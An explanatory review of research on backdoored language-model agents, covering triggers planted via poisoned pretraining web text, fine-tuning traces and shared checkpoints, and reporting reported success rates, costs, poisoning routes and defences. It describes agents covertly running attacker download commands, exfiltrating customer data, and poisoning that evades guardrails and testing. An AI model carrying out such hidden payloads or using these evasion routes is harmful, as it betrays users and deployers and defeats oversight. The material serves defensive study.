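# Hidden triggers in language models that can run code, use the network or write to databases

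## How a hidden trigger becomes an action when a model has tools

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Someone who can influence the training or edit the weights afterwards can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in the model's input. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, a date, a file path or a subject of conversation. The payload is what the model does when the trigger appears. In a chatbot, the payload can only be text, such as an insult or a false answer. But many models now run inside agents, where surrounding software carries out the model's output as terminal commands or calls to other programs, so the payload can be an action. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu,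 Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an agentic backdoor.

Developers train such models in stages. During pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of general text, much of it copied from the public web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent through fine-tuning, which uses smaller and more selective sets of examples, and often reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in training, and an open-weight model is one whose checkpoint anyone can download, run and modify.

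An attacker can intervene at any of these points. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes control of the training data from control of the model. An attacker who controls the data can poison it with harmful examples, while one who controls the model can change its weights or offer a tampered checkpoint to others. NIST also observes that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. A company that runs an agent may therefore have seen very little of how its model was made.

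Tampering with weights differs from hiding malware in a model file, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes both. Malicious code in the file or its metadata can run as soon as someone loads the model, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. Weights are tables of numbers and contain no program for these scanners to recognise. File formats that store only numbers therefore protect against malicious code that runs on loading, but not against tampered weights. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) point out in *Model-as-a-Trojan* that a file can load harmlessly and still hold a model that does damage once it runs.

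### History

Early research on backdoors concerned classifiers, whose only output is a label. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 doctored images to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000. The resulting system identified more than 90% of images containing a chosen visual pattern as a person the attacker had picked, and otherwise performed normally. In a physical version of the attack, the trigger was a pair of reading glasses. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, used triggers to cause actions instead. They fine-tuned three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to work in a terminal, on web pages and in an online shop, using at most 500 backdoor examples, which made up half of the fine-tuning data. When the trigger appeared, the agents downloaded a malicious program, clicked a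 planted button or bought a planted product in at least 85% of tests. The agents never did so without the trigger, and further training on trustworthy data did little to remove the behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, examined whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a model that writes code. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a policy paper from the US think tank IFP, describes models that inserted hidden flaws only under a trigger condition such as a stated year. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour in order to train it away. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so that they looked safer than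 they were.

### The agent loop

To open a file or delete a table, a language model needs a harness, the software that sits between the model and the machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the developer's instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

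The model only returns data. The harness turns a line of text into a running command, and it does this the same way whether the line came from ordinary problem-solving or from a backdoor. A deployer can intervene at this point by asking a person for approval, refusing certain commands or running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. These protections can cover less than they appear to. Codex applies its sandbox to its own shell tool, but not to tools that a user connects from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

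The output that flows back to the model matters too. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, write the loop as an update rule:

x_{t+1} = x_t ∪ {p_t, m_t, o_t}

Here x_t is everything visible to the model at step t, p_t is the plan it has just produced, m_t is whatever the agent retrieved from memory, and o_t is the tool's output. All four become part of the context for the next step. A trigger can therefore come from a log file, web page or database row that the agent reads, as well as from the user, and once it is in the context it can influence many later steps. Feng and colleagues found that, with a GPT-based model, triggers persisted in about 44% of attacks on planning, 78% of attacks on memory and 60% of attacks on tools. Those attacks acted through the agent's surroundings and did not change the model's weights, so the percentages are better evidence of how planted text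 persists across an agent's steps than of how often a tampered model would respond to its trigger.

A user who reads only the model's final message would see nothing wrong when a trigger fires. For example, a user asks the model to count the files in a folder, and the trigger is somewhere in the context. The model outputs the attacker's command, and the harness runs it and returns the output. The model then counts the files. Wang and colleagues built their training examples for the terminal agent this way, with the agent running the covert command first, then finishing the job and giving the correct number.

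### Backdoors and prompt injection

A model that nobody has tampered with can issue the same harmful command because of indirect prompt injection. In this attack, an attacker writes instructions into something the agent will read at run time, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they had come from the user. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through a single channel. Planting a backdoor instead requires influence over the training data or the weights, well before the agent starts work.

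This changes what a defender can look for. A filter can search an injected page for the malicious instruction, though current filters miss many of them. A page that sets off a backdoor may contain only an innocent-looking string, because the link between that string and the command is in the model's weights. Haryati and Zychlinski stress that a weight-carried attack involves no malicious prompt to filter and no poisoned document to clean. Replacing the model with a clean one removes the backdoor, but the agent's exposure to injected instructions then depends on the new model.

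An attack can combine a hidden trigger with prompt injection. If the trigger is a string that never occurs in ordinary text, the attacker still has to put it in front of the agent, and can do so through a doctored web page or support ticket, as in an injection. Wang and colleagues tested both typing the trigger directly and hiding it in the agent's environment. Hu and colleagues worry more about triggers that occur naturally on the victim's machine, because the attacker doesn't have to deliver them.

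### The argument and its premises

The case for treating agentic backdoors as a serious risk rests on four claims:

1. Implanting a backdoor is cheap.
2. Ordinary testing misses it.
3. One firing is enough.
4. The agent's permissions set the limit on the harm, however small the implant.

These claims need different evidence, and someone could accept some and reject others. If implanting a backdoor turned out to be expensive, only a few well-resourced attackers would pose a threat. If ordinary testing caught most backdoors, deployers could screen models and otherwise change little.

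Implanting a hidden trigger can take little data or retraining, but the attacker still needs access to the model or its training data. Wang and colleagues needed few examples, but those examples made up half of the fine-tuning set, so a real attacker would have to run the fine-tuning and persuade people to use the resulting model. Hu and colleagues poisoned a small fraction of the pretraining text, while Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, edited fewer than ten neurons without retraining the model. NIST cautions that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. Its documented cases, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from the public after release. However, NIST also notes that publishers of web-scale datasets may distribute lists of addresses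 instead of the content itself, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve.

**Ordinary testing misses the backdoor.** If none of a benchmark's inputs contains the trigger, a backdoored model and a clean one can score the same. Wang and colleagues found no harmful actions on clean inputs in any configuration they tried, and Hu and colleagues conclude that a capability test on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoor. Testing in the wrong setting can also miss it. Haryati and Zychlinski built a model that misbehaves only when a command-line tool is available, so someone testing it as a plain chatbot would see nothing wrong. Microsoft's scanner instead searches for traces that a backdoor leaves in a model's internal behaviour. It works without knowing the trigger in advance but requires access to the weights.

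**One firing is enough.** Suppose that the payload appears with probability p each time the agent meets the trigger. The chance that it stays silent once is 1 − p, and the chance that it stays silent n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one firing in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, this comes to about 95%, and with n = 69 it is about 50%. One of Hu and colleagues' measures counts a test as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produces the payload. They justify it by the same reasoning, since a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Such figures are not comparable with single-attempt rates, because a backdoor with a 1% chance per attempt would have a 28% chance over 32 independent attempts.

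The formula holds only if the exposures are independent and p is the same each time, which often won't be true in practice. If p averages 1% because one kind of request in a hundred always sets off the payload and the others never do, a company that sends the same kind of request 300 times has a 1% chance of setting it off, not the 95% the formula gives. More generally, if p varies between deployments, applying the formula to the average p overstates the risk to a typical deployment. The risk also depends on whose exposures are counted. If 300 companies each encounter the trigger once, each has a 1% risk, but the attacker who published the checkpoint has a 95% chance of at least one victim. Finally, n counts only encounters with the trigger, and an agent can do thousands of tasks without one.

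By the same arithmetic, testers can easily miss the triggered action. If p = 1%, a tester who happened to include the right trigger in each of ten test prompts would still have about a 90% chance of never seeing the action.

Repetition makes it likely that the trigger will fire at least once, and one firing can be enough because of the payload. In both Hu's and Zeng's experiments, the payload is a short command that downloads a script from an address the attacker controls and immediately runs it. The model needs only a few tokens, or short pieces of text, to write the command, but the script can be any length. The script sits on the attacker's server, so the attacker can rewrite it at any time without touching the model again. It might do nothing for months and then start copying passwords, so a defender who finds a harmless file at the address can't assume it was harmless before or will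 stay that way.

The attacker cannot change the address as easily as the script, because the address is part of what the model learned. If the agent's network rules permit connections only to approved addresses, or if someone takes the attacker's server down, the command fetches nothing.

**The agent's permissions determine how much harm an attacker can do.** Zeng and colleagues argue that the number of edited neurons limits how many tokens the implant can write, but not what the attacker can do, because the downloaded script runs with all of the agent's privileges. If the agent has a shell, network access and stored credentials, a triggered command gives the attacker roughly a remote login as the user. They describe this setup as the default in two popular open-source frameworks. The agent's permissions include everything it can reach, even if the deployer didn't mean to grant that access.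 For example, an agent confined to one project folder can do a good deal outside it if the folder contains a password for the company's cloud account. Permissions also limit the harm only if the sandbox or access rule that enforces them works.

### What code execution, network access and database writes each add

Code execution is the most general of the three. It lets an attacker run any program the machine will run, read any file the agent's account can read, and use any password or key found there to reach other systems. Without it, the attacker is limited to the tools the deployer chose and the arguments those tools accept. Code execution can also provide the other two capabilities. For example, a program that finds a database password and a route to the database can write to it, even if the deployer never gave the agent a database tool. On a machine with no network, though, the attacker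 can use only what the implanted command contains and what is already on the disk, so a destructive command would still work but a download would fail.

An agent that can read customer files and send requests to outside addresses can leak those files even if it cannot run arbitrary programs, because a web request can carry stolen text. The damage is hard to reverse, especially when the leaked data is something like a medical record, which a company can't cancel as it would a password. Network access can also bring in the attacker's script or a page that contains the trigger. Cutting it off therefore hinders several kinds of attack at once, but it also hinders a lot of legitimate work, because agents use the network to install software and read documentation.

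An attack that uses write access to a database needs neither a downloaded program nor a connection to the attacker. One valid statement, sent through a tool that the agent is supposed to use, can delete a table or change the account number on an invoice. In one of Feng and colleagues' test tasks, a trigger leads a coding agent to delete a database while it appears to be generating correct code. Staff will usually notice a deletion, and a company with recent backups can recover from it. A small alteration may go unnoticed for weeks, during which staff pay the invoice and other programs copy the wrong number into their own records. By then the backups may contain the error too, and restoring the original table would not correct the copies elsewhere.

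## Poisoned web pages that make an agent run a stranger's commands

Poisoning the pretraining text takes less access than any other way of planting a backdoor, because anyone can publish a web page and a developer may later copy it into a training set. Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker with only this access could plant an agentic backdoor. The attacker could add documents making up at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, but did not know the model's design, the rest of the data or the format in which the finished agent would receive its instructions, and could not influence post-training.

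The researchers trained their models from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained each model on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, with the poison mixed in at random positions. They then post-trained the models on clean data, starting with fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, a little under half of which were terminal work. Next, they trained the models to prefer the safer of two answers, using about 9,400 pairs, and finished with reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks. They trained each main configuration with three random seeds, and the results varied a great deal between seeds.

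### Triggers and poison documents

The researchers compared two triggers for the same download-and-run command. The rare-string trigger was an unusual punctuation mark repeated in a sequence that does not occur in ordinary text. In the test prompts, they put this string in a support ticket, chat message or log extract attached to an unrelated shell task, as an attacker might.

The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing the folder name "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The user supplies this trigger by asking for work on a file, so a filter can't remove it without breaking the request. The model did not have to memorise particular paths. After fine-tuning, the 4B model responded to 92.0% of prompts with paths absent from the poisoned data and 92.2% of prompts with paths included in it.

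Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the poisoned documents. To vary them, the researchers listed 20 areas of computer infrastructure, 500 topics within each, and a range of styles such as forum answers, changelogs and manual pages. Every document linked the trigger to the command through either a demonstration or a declaration. A demonstration is a mock conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration states the link as a fact in ordinary prose. For example, a note accompanying a code change mentions in passing that a certain folder now requires the install command.

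Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the 4B model after all post-training, they gave a Pass@32 of 92.7% with the ordinary string, against 3.2% for demonstrations, and 10.5% against 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of replying, which many clean conversations in post-training can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something closer to a belief about what a situation requires. On their account, post-training teaches the model to use a terminal but never contradicts that belief, so the model can still act on it in a conversation format absent from the poison.

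*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support for this. It found that fine-tuning a model on documents written as if a claim were true often, but not always, implants a genuine belief. However, fine-tuning exposes the model to a much higher concentration of such documents than poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining corpus does, and Hu and colleagues did not measure what their models believed. Their declarations also came in 50 styles and their demonstrations in 20, so some of the gap could be due to variety. Whatever the cause, a developer who screens the corpus only for fake agent conversations would miss the declarations, which were the more effective poison.

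### How often the command appeared

The table gives the results for declarations at a 0.1% poison rate, after all post-training. Pass@1 is the share of individual attempts that contained the command. Each figure is the average over three seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Model | Trigger | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary string | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
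| 4B | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| 1.7B | Ordinary string | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| 1.7B | Rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 0.6B | Ordinary string | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| 0.6B | Rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |

The backdoor survived post-training, and its measured success rate rose. With the ordinary string, the 4B model's Pass@32 was 30.2% straight after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning, and it barely changed in the two later stages. The researchers attribute the rise to fine-tuning teaching the model the conversation format used in the tests, which it does not yet know straight after pretraining.

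Pass@32 overstates the risk of a single use. A user whose task contains the rare string once faces a risk of about 1.8%, not 10.5%. The two columns also show that the risk varies a lot between prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, and on those prompts the command appeared in roughly one attempt in six. Repeating one kind of task many times therefore adds less risk than the formula for independent attempts implies. With the ordinary string, even the single-use risk is high, since the 4B model produced the command about half the time.

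These figures count outputs that contain the command, not machines that ran it. A second model classified samples of the outputs and rated 98.5% of the ordinary-string commands and 93.7% of the rare-string ones as working if pasted into a shell.

Without a trigger, the poisoned models looked normal. On 300 ordinary shell requests, they never produced the command at any point after post-training began. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, they produced it in at most 0.06% of outputs. Models trained without poison never produced it. Benchmark scores did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones. At 4B, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests after pretraining, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. On shell requests after post-training, the poisoned declaration models gave exactly the expected command 11.5% of the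 time and the clean model 11.9%.

The ordinary-string prompts were requests to set up or configure a system, and some mentioned a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. For the rare-string prompts, the researchers excluded download and installation tasks because these might set off the command by themselves. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% therefore reflects the kind of task as well as the kind of trigger. Hu and colleagues report no test of the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, which would show how much of the effect depends on the folder name and how much on being asked to install something. The clean models' results can't replace this test, because those models were never trained on the attacker's address.

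The ordinary string also has a drawback for the attacker. A general benchmark won't contain the target's file paths, but the target's staff will use them constantly. If setup requests of the kind in the test trigger the backdoor 50.9% of the time on average, the chance that ten different ones would all pass without incident is less than one in a thousand. The targeted company would quickly expose this backdoor if it tested the agent on its own files in a sandbox and someone read the commands. The rare string is much harder to find by chance, but it also triggers the backdoor much less often.

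### How many documents it takes

Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus takes 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. A language model could write them for about $1,000, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Getting them into the corpus would be harder.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller numbers of poisoned documents, mostly with the rare string. In the 4B model, 50,000 documents gave a Pass@32 of 0.8%, while 2,500 gave 1.4%, or 14 prompts out of 1,000. The researchers attribute the lower rate with more poison to noise, since they trained only one model at each of these levels. The model trained with 2,500 documents had a Pass@1 of 0.07%, or roughly 22 outputs in 32,000. The same tasks without the trigger produced none, so the backdoor was probably real, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

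With 250 documents, the command never appeared after post-training in any of five runs, which covered both triggers and several model sizes. For the ordinary string, there are hardly any results between 250 documents and about 500,000. In the smaller models, 2,500 documents left its success rate at zero by the end of training. At 4B, Hu and colleagues tested it with 250 documents, which failed, and with about 500,000, which nearly always succeeded over 32 attempts. The number of documents needed for the strongest version of the attack could lie anywhere in that range.

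Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower number that has had more publicity. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. With 100 documents the attack failed. The larger models were trained on over 20 times more clean text, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack. For the 13B model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

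In that experiment, the model only had to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and any random text would do. Hu's model had to reproduce an exact command with an exact address, in an unfamiliar conversation format, after three more stages of training. Souly and colleagues measured their main result at the end of pretraining and did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They list agentic backdoors as an open question, along with whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

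Souly's and Hu's poisoned datasets also differed less in total text than in document count, because Souly's documents were longer. Souly's averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens, while Hu's 2,500 documents came to about 500,000. With these similar amounts of poisoned text, Souly's team got reliable gibberish before post-training, and Hu's team got a command in 0.07% of outputs after post-training. Hu's 250-document runs contained only about 50,000 tokens of poison, so their failure does not contradict Souly's result.

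How hard it is to attack a large developer depends more on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share would mean about 50 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. If a fixed number is enough, the attacker would still need only 500,000. Souly's results support a fixed number, at least for simple payloads and corpora of up to 260 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues used the same corpus size in all their main runs, so those runs can't show which applies to commands. In one extra run, a 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poison documents reached a Pass@32 of 20.8% with the rare string. That is well above the 4.0% average for the same model size with ten times as many poison documents in a larger corpus. Because results vary so much between seeds, this single run is weak evidence,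 and more runs are needed.

### Getting poison into a training corpus

Hu and colleagues mixed their poisoned documents into FineWeb after its creators had filtered it, so the experiment didn't test whether a real attacker's documents could get past the filters. Evidence on that has to come from other research.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison training data. The first, which NIST also describes, is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of either of two datasets containing hundreds of millions of images. They bought some domains, served no poison, and used the incoming requests to confirm that people were still downloading the datasets. The second way uses Wikipedia, which publishes regular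 snapshots of its articles. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can vandalise it just beforehand, and the vandalism stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the site. The researchers estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, but acknowledged that rate limits and bans would probably keep an attacker below that figure.

They looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain route and found none. They warned the maintainers, who then added cryptographic hashes to six datasets so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. This check also rejects files with harmless changes. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes.

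Neither route makes it easy to place half a million documents in a modern text corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, argued that a 0.1% poison rate was practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of one open training set, and an attacker who could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.27% of the whole set. Newer corpora rely on Wikipedia much less. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in a recent open corpus, and note that FineWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

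Graf and colleagues therefore studied a route through the wider web, in which an attacker uses automated tools to post comments on other people's sites. They broke the chance that a comment reaches the training data into three parts:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page survives filtering)

They estimated these at 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% from a sample of Common Crawl pages and the filters of one open corpus, which multiply to about 0.13%. They calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents. Advertisements turned out not to work, because their text does not appear in the part of the page that crawlers save.

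At the same 0.13%, placing 500,000 documents would take attempts on about 380 million pages. Most would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would still need about 13 million successful posts, a very large spam campaign that site owners and spam filters would have many chances to notice. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues catalogued accepted posts from people without an account. The researchers posted only to their own test sites, so the estimate leaves out any defences that are invisible in a saved page. Their comments were also short, averaging about 38 words, and sat within someone else's page. Hu's poison consisted of whole documents, so it is unclear whether a model would learn the same rule from scattered comments.

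An attacker could instead fill their own website. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone can put a billion tokens of arbitrary text on a site. In an article about the 250-document result, Anthropic says attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get their data into the training set at all, since someone with one guaranteed page could always make it longer. The number of documents is therefore a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. A well-placed source that developers trust could be more useful to an attacker than millions of comments, but Graf and colleagues' percentages apply to comments and don't show how much of an attacker's own site would end up in the training data.

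Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this on several kinds of poison, a trigger string survived in only 6.7% of documents, while plain claims that one product was better than another survived in about 65%. A declaration about file paths might survive more often than a rare trigger string, but the rewritten text would also have to keep the attacker's address exactly, and Graf and colleagues did not test whether it would.

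A defender can also search for the download address. Hu and colleagues argue that declarations leave little for a filter to detect, because they read like ordinary technical writing and follow no fixed template. But every document in their experiment pointed to the same address. Legitimate installation guides contain similar commands, so a filter could not reject every document that has one, but it is unusual for an obscure address to appear in hundreds of thousands of unrelated documents. A developer could find such an address by counting how often each one appears in the corpus, without knowing the trigger. This would work less well against an attack that needed only a few thousand documents. An attacker might also try to spread the payload over many addresses, though the model might then learn none of them properly.

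Developers can also make it harder for poisoned text to get into the training data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. These measures don't help a company that downloads a finished model, but the company can still restrict what the agent can run.

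### Larger models and real training recipes

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they trained, because average attack success rose with each increase in size. But the ranges across seeds often overlap between sizes, and three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are limited evidence about models that are orders of magnitude larger.

Other experiments have given mixed results on the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues found almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues, who trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% poison, found that larger models were more vulnerable to an attack that made them repeat private text from their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. Graf and colleagues found the reverse of Hu's trend after fine-tuning. Their poison favoured one brand over another and used no trigger. In their smallest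 model, with 65 million parameters, it shifted preferences by 18.6 percentage points before fine-tuning and 7.4 after. In their largest, with 1.3 billion, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning data can touch on a general opinion but is unlikely to contain the trigger for a command. Nobody has tested both kinds of poison on the same models.

Frontier developers also train their models differently. Many add a phase after pretraining that gives high-quality data extra weight, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how this would affect the poison. Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning used 200 single-turn tasks and took 8 to 9 hours on four processors. Commercial agents are trained far more, on much longer tasks. The extra training might remove the backdoor, or it might leave the backdoor intact because the trigger never comes up. Some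 payloads may not survive even modest post-training. Three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks did, but one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not.

Finally, the payload was a fixed string, so the model learned only to reproduce one command. Hu and colleagues did not show that poisoned web text can teach an agent to adapt its command to the machine it runs on. They also leave open whether it can teach a coding agent to write a different, well-hidden flaw into each program it edits, in which case defenders would have no repeated address to search for.

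## Coding agents compromised through fine-tuning data and shared checkpoints

Fine-tuning gives an attacker a much smaller dataset to corrupt than pretraining does. A company can build an agent for a particular job by fine-tuning an existing model on a few thousand recordings of an agent doing similar work. Each recording, called a trace, alternates between the agent's inputs, such as a web page or a tool's output, and its actions. Paying people to produce traces is expensive, so developers increasingly have a strong "teacher" model do the tasks and train a cheaper "student" model on its traces. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies three places where an attacker can interfere with this process: the traces themselves, the websites and tools the teacher uses while producing them, and the model the company starts from.

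The researchers tested all three on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses a shop's or an airline's software to serve a simulated customer. In WebArena, it completes tasks on realistic websites. Most of the students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The payload was a tool call that sent the customer's details, or a description of the user's task, to an address the attacker chose. This required a tool that could contact outside addresses, so the researchers added one to the web agent. They suggest that if an agent lacks such access, an attacker could instead make it delete data, change permissions or send emails through an approved account.

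### Poisoned traces

An attacker can pose as a data provider and supply a collection of agent traces. Most are genuine, but in a few, the agent reads something containing the trigger, carries out the payload as its next action, and then continues the task. A company that fine-tunes on the collection trains its own agent to do the same. The attacker has to know which tools the agent will have and how it calls them, because the harness would reject a malformed call. Popular agent frameworks publish these details.

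Boisvert and colleagues started from 4,000 successful traces for the customer-service agent. With 100 poisoned traces, or 2.5%, the attack succeeded in 97.1% of tests. With 80 it succeeded in 1.0%, and with 40 it never did. Because the rise is steep, a small change in the model or the data could move the threshold, so 80 traces cannot be assumed safe. The web agent learned from about 45,000 single steps. Poisoning 454 of them, or 1%, gave a success rate of 99.1%, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. These shares are far below the 50% that Wang and colleagues used in *BadAgent*. The poisoned agents also completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

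With 200 poisoned customer-service traces, the attack succeeded in 47.0% of tests on a 3-billion-parameter model and in more than 99% of tests on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The trigger's wording strongly affected how often it worked. On the web tasks, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. With 25% poisoned, the random string worked 59.0% of the time, but the agent completed only 11.4% of its ordinary tasks, down from 21.6%. Hu and colleagues also found that natural triggers worked better than rare strings, but they tested the two on different kinds of task. Boisvert and colleagues used the same tasks for both, so their result is better evidence that the wording itself matters. A developer who searches training data for strange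 strings would be looking for the less effective kind of trigger.

The researchers also screened the data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. None caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples in either setting. One wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service data because it reacted to the addresses and card details that such work normally involves. These guardrails look for harmful content, but a tool call that sends a customer record somewhere can look like routine business. Every poisoned example contained a call to the attacker's address, so searching for unexpected addresses, as with poisoned web pages, might work better. The tests did not include such a check.

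### Traces recorded in a hostile environment

An attacker who can't supply traces may still be able to influence what the teacher records by putting a prompt injection in a web page or a tool's output. If the teacher obeys it, the recording contains the injected text followed by the harmful action, and the developer trains the student on that recording. The injection then has a lasting effect on the student, which was not running when the attacker wrote it. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning.

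In the customer-service version, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log activity for compliance. Its output included an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. Of 4,000 recordings, 200 were poisoned. In the web version, the researchers hid the instructions in page elements invisible to people. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B explored the sites, other copies described what each explorer seemed to be trying to do, and others discarded recordings that made little sense. After this filtering, 1,242 of about 54,000 examples (2.3%) still contained the attack.

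The researchers then gave the student the same injected text and measured how often it followed the instruction. The rate rose from 17% before fine-tuning to 100% afterwards in customer-service tests, and from 41% to 91.7% in web tests. Because the trigger is itself an instruction, the experiment shows that poisoned recordings can make an agent far more likely to follow a particular injection, but not that they can link a harmful action to an innocent-looking string. The comparison would also be stronger if it included a student fine-tuned on clean recordings, since fine-tuning might change how readily a model follows injected text even without poison.

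Fine-tuning on the poisoned recordings raised the share of customer-service tasks completed from 22.6% to 43.8% and the share of web tasks from 0.6% to 16.3%. These gains came from the useful examples that made up most of the recordings, not from the poison. But a company that saw its agent improve would have little reason to suspect the data.

Screening should be easier here, because the recordings contain the injected instructions in plain text. One guardrail, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples without flagging any clean ones. Two others caught none in either the web or the customer-service setting, and Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the injected text manipulated the guardrails too. They calculate that 372 poisoned web examples would get past AprielGuard, more than the 225 at which direct poisoning began to work. This is weak evidence that the attack would succeed,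 because the success rate at 225 was merely above zero. The evidence is stronger for customer service, where the best filter would leave 158 poisoned traces and 100 had been enough for a 97.1% success rate.

### Checkpoints that are already tampered with

A company can also inherit a backdoor by starting from someone else's model. An attacker fine-tunes a capable model on poisoned traces and publishes the checkpoint. The company downloads it and fine-tunes it again on its own clean data, and might expect this second round of training to overwrite the hidden behaviour.

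Boisvert and colleagues tested this on heavily poisoned models, with poisoning rates of 50% for the customer-service model and 25% for the web model. They trained the customer-service model further on up to 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 came from the airline tasks used for testing. The rest were general examples of tool use. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The web model faced a harder test, retraining on a clean version of the data they had originally poisoned, and the attack succeeded every time. As in Hu's experiment, the clean training probably never contradicted what the model had learned about the trigger. A lightly poisoned model might lose its backdoor more easily, but an attacker who controls the whole training run can poison the model heavily.

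The researchers tested two ways of detecting the backdoor while the agent worked. One was *Watch the Weights*, a published method that finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights and flags tasks that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. Its baseline for normal activity comes from sample data, and the available samples did not match the agent's real work closely enough.

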